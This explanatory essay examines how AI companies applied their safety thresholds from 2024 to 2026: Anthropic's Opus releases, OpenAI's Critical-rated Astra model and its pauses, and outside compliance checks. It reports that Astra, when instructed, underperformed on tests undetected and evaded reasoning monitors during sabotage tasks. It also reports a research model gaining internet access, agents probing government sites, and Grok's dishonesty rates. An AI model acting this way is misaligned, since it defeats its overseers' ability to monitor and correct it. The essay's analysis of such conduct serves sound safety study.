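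New York came closer to creating a duty to stop. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act that December in return for amendments that made it more like California's law and removed the ban. The amended act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires companies to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

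Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories define "acceptable" themselves, and a lenient definition would weaken the promise. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks even if they don't sign. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine one that refuses. Of the three sets of rules, only the EU's gives a regulator this kind of power over a model its developer considers safe enough.

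Both Anthropic and OpenAI want governments to do more. Amodei proposes US legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside the companies, limit how fast AI may improve itself, and control the pace of frontier development. OpenAI wants governments to establish shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic also plans to publish more detailed policy ideas on the pace of development. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, expects the incoming Congress to want stricter rules but notes that President Trump could veto them. Until such a law passes, an American company that continues past its own threshold mostly just has to explain its decision.

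### Premortems and weak assumptions

None of the five frameworks appears to require a premortem or a ranking of assumptions, although several include related exercises. Meta's 2025 framework started with catastrophic outcomes and worked backwards to the ways a model might cause them, much as a premortem does. The EU code calls for companies to develop scenarios of how each systemic risk could lead to harm. In both cases, experts describe what might go wrong, but the team that built the model does not have to assume that its release has failed.

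Anthropic has to ask its staff to criticize each Risk Report, including any weak methods and gaps in the analysis. It then sends the criticism with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer before they decide, and afterwards to the board and the Trust. This gives doubters a way to reach the people in charge, but it comes late, after the company has written its argument.

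The reports contain much of what a team would need to rank its assumptions. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about dangerous behaviour by AI into eight main claims and words each to reflect the company's confidence in it. It calls severe, widespread misalignment that testers have missed "very unlikely", but considers it only "somewhat likely" that other protections would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic would still have to rank these weaknesses to decide which to test first.

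## What companies did when models neared their thresholds

A company can easily follow its safety framework until a model nears a threshold and obeying the rules would mean extra work, a delay or a halt. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reached that point several times since 2025, and in most cases the published rule is specific enough to compare with what the company did.

### Anthropic's first year

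Anthropic had trouble following its policy exactly even before its models neared the thresholds. In October 2024, it listed four ways it had fallen short during the policy's first year. It had run tests late, left out elicitation techniques, not proven its safety margin and, without first changing the policy, replaced the tasks the policy named for testing whether a model could work independently. Anthropic thought the new tasks measured the same ability better.

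The missing techniques probably mattered most. One of them, best-of-N, lets a model attempt a task several times and counts the best result. A model that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Criminals can try repeatedly, so a test that allows only one attempt can make a dangerous model look weak. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, and concluded that all four shortfalls posed minimal danger. That is believable for the models of 2024, but Anthropic was judging its own breaches.

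Anthropic concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better way to track whether it complied. It had good reason to want better tracking, but its case for flexibility was weaker, because a harmless breach is poor evidence that a rule was too strict. Breaking a safety rule will usually do no harm while models are weak, just as most unstable aircraft approaches end in a normal landing.

### Safeguards for Claude Opus 4

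The first serious test was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025. The company's policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below this threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored 63% on average, about 2.5 times the 25% average of those who had only the internet. Anthropic had estimated that the risk would stay acceptable if a model multiplied scores by up to 2.8, and that multiplying them by 5 or more would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8, but the trial had so few participants that the true figure could easily have been above it. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold,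 but released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards because it decided that it could not rule out the danger.

The policy had also given the company time to prepare. In October 2024, seven months before Opus 4 needed these safeguards, Anthropic had published a non-binding plan for them. The plan described checks on who could use a model, software to screen requests and answers in real time, later review of suspicious conversations, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways around the other three.

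The security half of the rule held up less well. On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves that the stronger standard had to protect the model's weights against. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may be unrealistic to expect a company to stop a skilled spy on its own staff. But Anthropic's 2024 plan included a programme against insider threats and strict limits on employees' access to the weights. By mid-May, the company must have known that Opus 4 might need the stronger standard. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it would have met the original wording in time. Under the rules for Model M, the company could not have loosened the standard so late without publishing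 strong new evidence.

### Thresholds that became harder to test

Anthropic's threshold for AI research was harder to test than thresholds for biological weapons, where testers can at least compare people who use a model with people who don't. From March 2025, Anthropic's policy had two levels for AI research. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic would then have to write a detailed argument about the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own, and how the company had reduced that risk.

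On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this level. It added that ruling the level out with confidence was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Most of the automatic tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. These employees knew the work well, but their employer wanted to release the model.

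Besides relying on the survey, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage for Opus 4.6. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It therefore did much of what the threshold would have required without conceding that Opus 4.6 had crossed it. That is a sensible response to an unclear result. It worked because writing a report is a small burden compared with a delay, and a company would find it much harder to volunteer for a halt.

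Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy, including this threshold. The new threshold concerned AI that doubled the pace of progress, and readers noticed that this could mean either that AI systems improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. A company would probably reach the second point earlier, since researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for the same computers to finish their experiments. In April, Anthropic clarified that it had meant the first, and said that this did not significantly change the policy. It may always have intended that reading, but it was the one that would take longer to trigger. Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, so the clarification did not postpone the decision for long.

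In May 2026, Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, explaining that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the revised threshold. A company should correct a threshold that measures the wrong thing, and Anthropic published a marked-up copy that lets readers compare the two versions. But readers also need to know whether a later finding depends on the change. Anthropic could state whether each new model would have crossed the old threshold, at least for the first year after a revision.

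Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, agreed in November that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold, but he doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. OpenAI had seen such a jump a few months earlier, in a test where models tried to break 22 pieces of software similar to those in its own systems. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke one of them and Astra broke ten. A company that had set its warning level by assuming each model would be only slightly better than the last would have had no warning.

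### Astra, date by date

Astra is the best-documented case of a model reaching a company's highest threshold. OpenAI's framework rated a model Critical for cybersecurity if it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

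| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI found or announced | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | It had paused some training for two weeks | Kept its largest planned training run on hold; began rewriting its framework |
| 28 August | New requirements for training were in place | Restarted a large training run |
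| 1 September | Astra was Critical | Judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Astra was ready for general use | Released it, with limits on its most advanced hacking abilities |
| 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models |

OpenAI reacted quickly to the first result. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached its conclusion the night before publication, after a few days of tests. OpenAI began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools, including in training, and promised to let government agencies and outside safety groups test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

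The evidence for the rating on 1 September was strong but not entirely consistent. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used web browser to attack and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also found a way to take control of a well-protected operating system in 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, saw a similar improvement. In its main test, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully protected target, and neither model solved any of its seven hardest challenges.

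OpenAI could have used Irregular's result to argue that Astra was still one level lower, but it chose the more demanding rating, which counts in its favour. The definition allowed either rating because the framework did not specify how many systems counted as "many".

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the scoring rules, as the same tests show. For biology, OpenAI counted a model's refusals as correct answers, because a model that refuses a question may still know the answer. On one set of questions about laboratory work, Astra scored 63% without this rule and 90% with it, and the warning level was 80%. OpenAI also introduced three new tests for the Critical level in biology and retired two old ones. It had chosen the new warning levels with advice from 14 outside experts and described them as preliminary. OpenAI published Astra's scores on the old tests too, and all were below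 the warning level, so the change made no difference to the result. Publishing them was useful because a company that changes its tests as a powerful model arrives could be looking for easier ones.

### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, during development as well as before release. OpenAI said that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

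OpenAI did not update the text before Astra reached the Critical level. It had written the text when its models were well below that level, and an appendix gave pages of example safeguards for the High level but none for Critical. OpenAI had said only that it expected to write an update, so it did not break a promise, but as a result nobody outside the company knew what a Critical standard would require.

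It is harder to judge whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt. After 7 August it continued some training and testing of Astra under stricter controls, and it restarted the large run four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. OpenAI could offer two defences. The first is that between 7 August and 1 September it had not decided that Astra was Critical, only that it could not rule this out. Under the rule that Anthropic applied to Opus 4, failing to rule out the danger would have counted as crossing the threshold. OpenAI's framework called for additional safeguards for models that OpenAI forecast would become Critical, but the instruction to halt did not clearly apply to them.

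The second defence is that the halt applied only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and that OpenAI did so in August. It announced new security rules on 7 August and described more of them on 18 August. If those rules were the Critical standard, OpenAI was entitled to continue any work that met them. But the company never called them that, and the system card contains no separate Critical standard. So an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI decided what would be safe enough and then met that standard, or built what it could in four weeks and judged the result sufficient.

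The release itself is easier to assess, because the framework left that decision to OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI followed its procedure. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed a report on the safeguards and made a recommendation, and the leaders then judged the safeguards sufficient. But the framework set no minimum figure for the safeguards, so following the procedure could not show that they were good enough.

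OpenAI published a good deal of evidence about Astra's safeguards. The model refused 91.5% of a set of requests for help with hacking that attackers had disguised to get past earlier models, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a criminal's attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would get past the model's own refusals about half the time. The released version has further protections, including software that blocks dangerous answers. Four outside companies attacked the complete system with more information than an ordinary user would have, and none found a way past it that met OpenAI's definition of a serious failure. OpenAI's account omits the number of attempts they made, so readers cannot calculate an upper limit on the bypass rate as they could for Model M.

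But when testers told Astra to evade the software that monitors its reasoning, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitoring during sabotage tasks. One possible response listed in OpenAI's framework was to require that the argument for the safeguards hold up even against a model with this ability. OpenAI instead stressed that Astra broke security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol when nobody told it to misbehave. That evidence is relevant, but it concerns what the model tends to do rather than what it can do. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that the absence of failures in its tests did not establish that Astra would be reliable in other settings.

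OpenAI also kept Astra's most advanced hacking abilities from ordinary users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Defenders build demonstration attacks to find out whether a flaw is serious. In tests, Astra completed 92% of requests to build one for approved defenders, but only 2.4% with the ordinary safeguards. OpenAI chose to proceed under stated conditions, and most of the burden fell on legitimate security workers who did not yet have approval.

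### Real cost, or rules that bent?

On a favourable reading of these events, the criteria led a company to accept delays and greater computing needs. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run and kept a significant number of other jobs paused until they met the new security rules. It allowed safety research to resume first. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by about 20%.

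On an unfavourable reading, companies relaxed their rules as soon as the rules applied. Eleven days after OpenAI first suspected that a model was Critical, it announced that it would rewrite its framework. It released the model, its first with that rating, 27 days after the first suspicion. It let its leaders decide whether the safeguards were sufficient and never published the standard they used. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but neither was stopping. Anthropic told Axios that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary, a claim that outsiders had little means of checking.

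The threshold was only partly responsible for the slowdown, though both readings assume it was the cause. OpenAI later explained that the two-week pause in training followed one of its July 2026 security incidents. That pause would probably have happened even if the company had no framework. The framework played a larger part in the measures that began on 7 August: monitoring all of Astra's work with tools, pausing jobs that did not meet the stricter rules, and delaying the release. But executives had just dealt with a damaging incident, so they had other reasons to be careful.

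Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, asked whether OpenAI had caught the danger in time, since the incidents came before the rating. The timing reveals a weakness in the thresholds. They depended on what a model could do in tests, and a rule that adds protection only after a high test result offers none when the company misjudges the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the company had underestimated the model involved in the most serious incident, which Constantin reported was why OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model.

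The unfavourable reading seems more accurate about the instruction to halt, and the favourable one about everything else. The Critical threshold worked as a tripwire rather than a stop criterion, because work on the model continued and nobody had said in advance what would allow a release. Opus 4 followed the same pattern. In both cases, the company could not rule out danger, so it strengthened its safeguards and then released the model. That may have been the right decision both times, since a well-protected model can be safe enough to release. But neither case shows that a company would hold back a finished model for long if its safeguards were inadequate.

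The pause in September had even less to do with a capability threshold. OpenAI says it began on 20 September, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) described a decision made on 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that it was reviewing how its AI agents had behaved on government websites. If OpenAI's date is right, the public learned of the pause several days after it began. OpenAI said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It did not specify the safeguards or what would make it confident, so outsiders could not judge whether it had met the condition when training restarted on 1 October. OpenAI also said that it expected to pause again as new problems appeared. It could write the conditions for restarting in advance, as Biogen's designers should have done for their futility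 rule.

OpenAI did write one good stop criterion during August. It aims for its monitoring software to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the staff on call have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that if they can't, they must immediately pause the training run or test. The rule has a trigger, a deadline, an action and people to carry it out. Most importantly, an unclear result leads to a pause. The rule is much more precise than the instruction to halt at the Critical level, probably because engineers wrote it for a situation they expected to face every week.

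### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind sets early-warning levels below its critical capability levels. In 2025, it found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the warning level for help with cyberattacks, but not the critical level. It responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up work on safeguards. That is how a warning level should work, because the company acted before the model reached the critical level. But it made the model available in March and published the first safety information about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused it of breaking an international pledge to be open about safety testing. Google had described the early version as experimental. A company that can postpone its safety report by calling a release experimental has a large loophole, since people can misuse experimental models too.

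xAI's limits are numbers, so outsiders can see how close its models come to them. On its honesty test, where the limit is 50%, Grok 4 gave dishonest answers 43% of the time. In November 2025, its successor, Grok 4.1, did so 46% of the time in its ordinary mode and 49% when it reasoned at length before answering. All three results passed, although honesty was getting worse. If the test had 1,000 questions, a score of 49% would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 52%, so a company that assumed the model was dishonest until the data proved otherwise would have failed it. As with the valve in Liang's experiments, a limit can become a target, though the scores alone can't show whether that happened here. xAI was also late with the framework itself. In February 2025, it promised a final version within three months, and it published one in August.

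Meta's decisions are harder to check because its 2025 thresholds depended on experts' judgement. When Meta released a model under those rules, outsiders could infer only that the company's senior leaders had judged the model's risk to be below the High level.

### Who checks whether a company complied

In all these cases, most of the evidence about compliance comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic disclosed its shortfalls in 2024, and OpenAI disclosed its pauses and described its own compliance in its system card. A company that ignored a rule and said nothing might therefore look better than one that disclosed missing a deadline by three days.

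Outsiders have occasionally found a possible breach by comparing a company's documents. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California's SB 53, by using the model without the required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that the requirement applied only to models that could also carry out long tasks independently, and that it had no evidence this one could.

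Each side's interpretation of the wording is defensible. OpenAI required the safeguards for any High model in large-scale internal use, with no exception. But its explanation of the requirement described the danger as arising "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI chose the interpretation that let it proceed, and had no outside body to ask. The criterion for Model M would have delayed the release until somebody independent had settled the disagreement.

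The outside reviewers now working at both companies could find such problems, but they have mostly studied the models and the risk rather than whether the company followed its framework. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades AI companies on safety, but it relies largely on public documents and the companies' answers to its questions, while an auditor would also need internal records.

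In its 2024 policy, Anthropic promised to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. SB 53 does not require an independent audit. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet the requirements of California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but said that this also included internal practices that went beyond the law. An auditor of OpenAI would first have to establish whether the instruction to halt at the Critical level was a legal commitment or one of those additional practices.

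To finish an audit of Astra, an auditor would need only the date OpenAI wrote down its Critical standard, a list of the jobs that continued after 7 August with the controls on each, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and any objections to it. OpenAI obeyed its rule if it wrote the standard before deciding to restart the large training run and the jobs that continued met that standard. Writing the standard afterwards, or never writing one, would have broken the rule.
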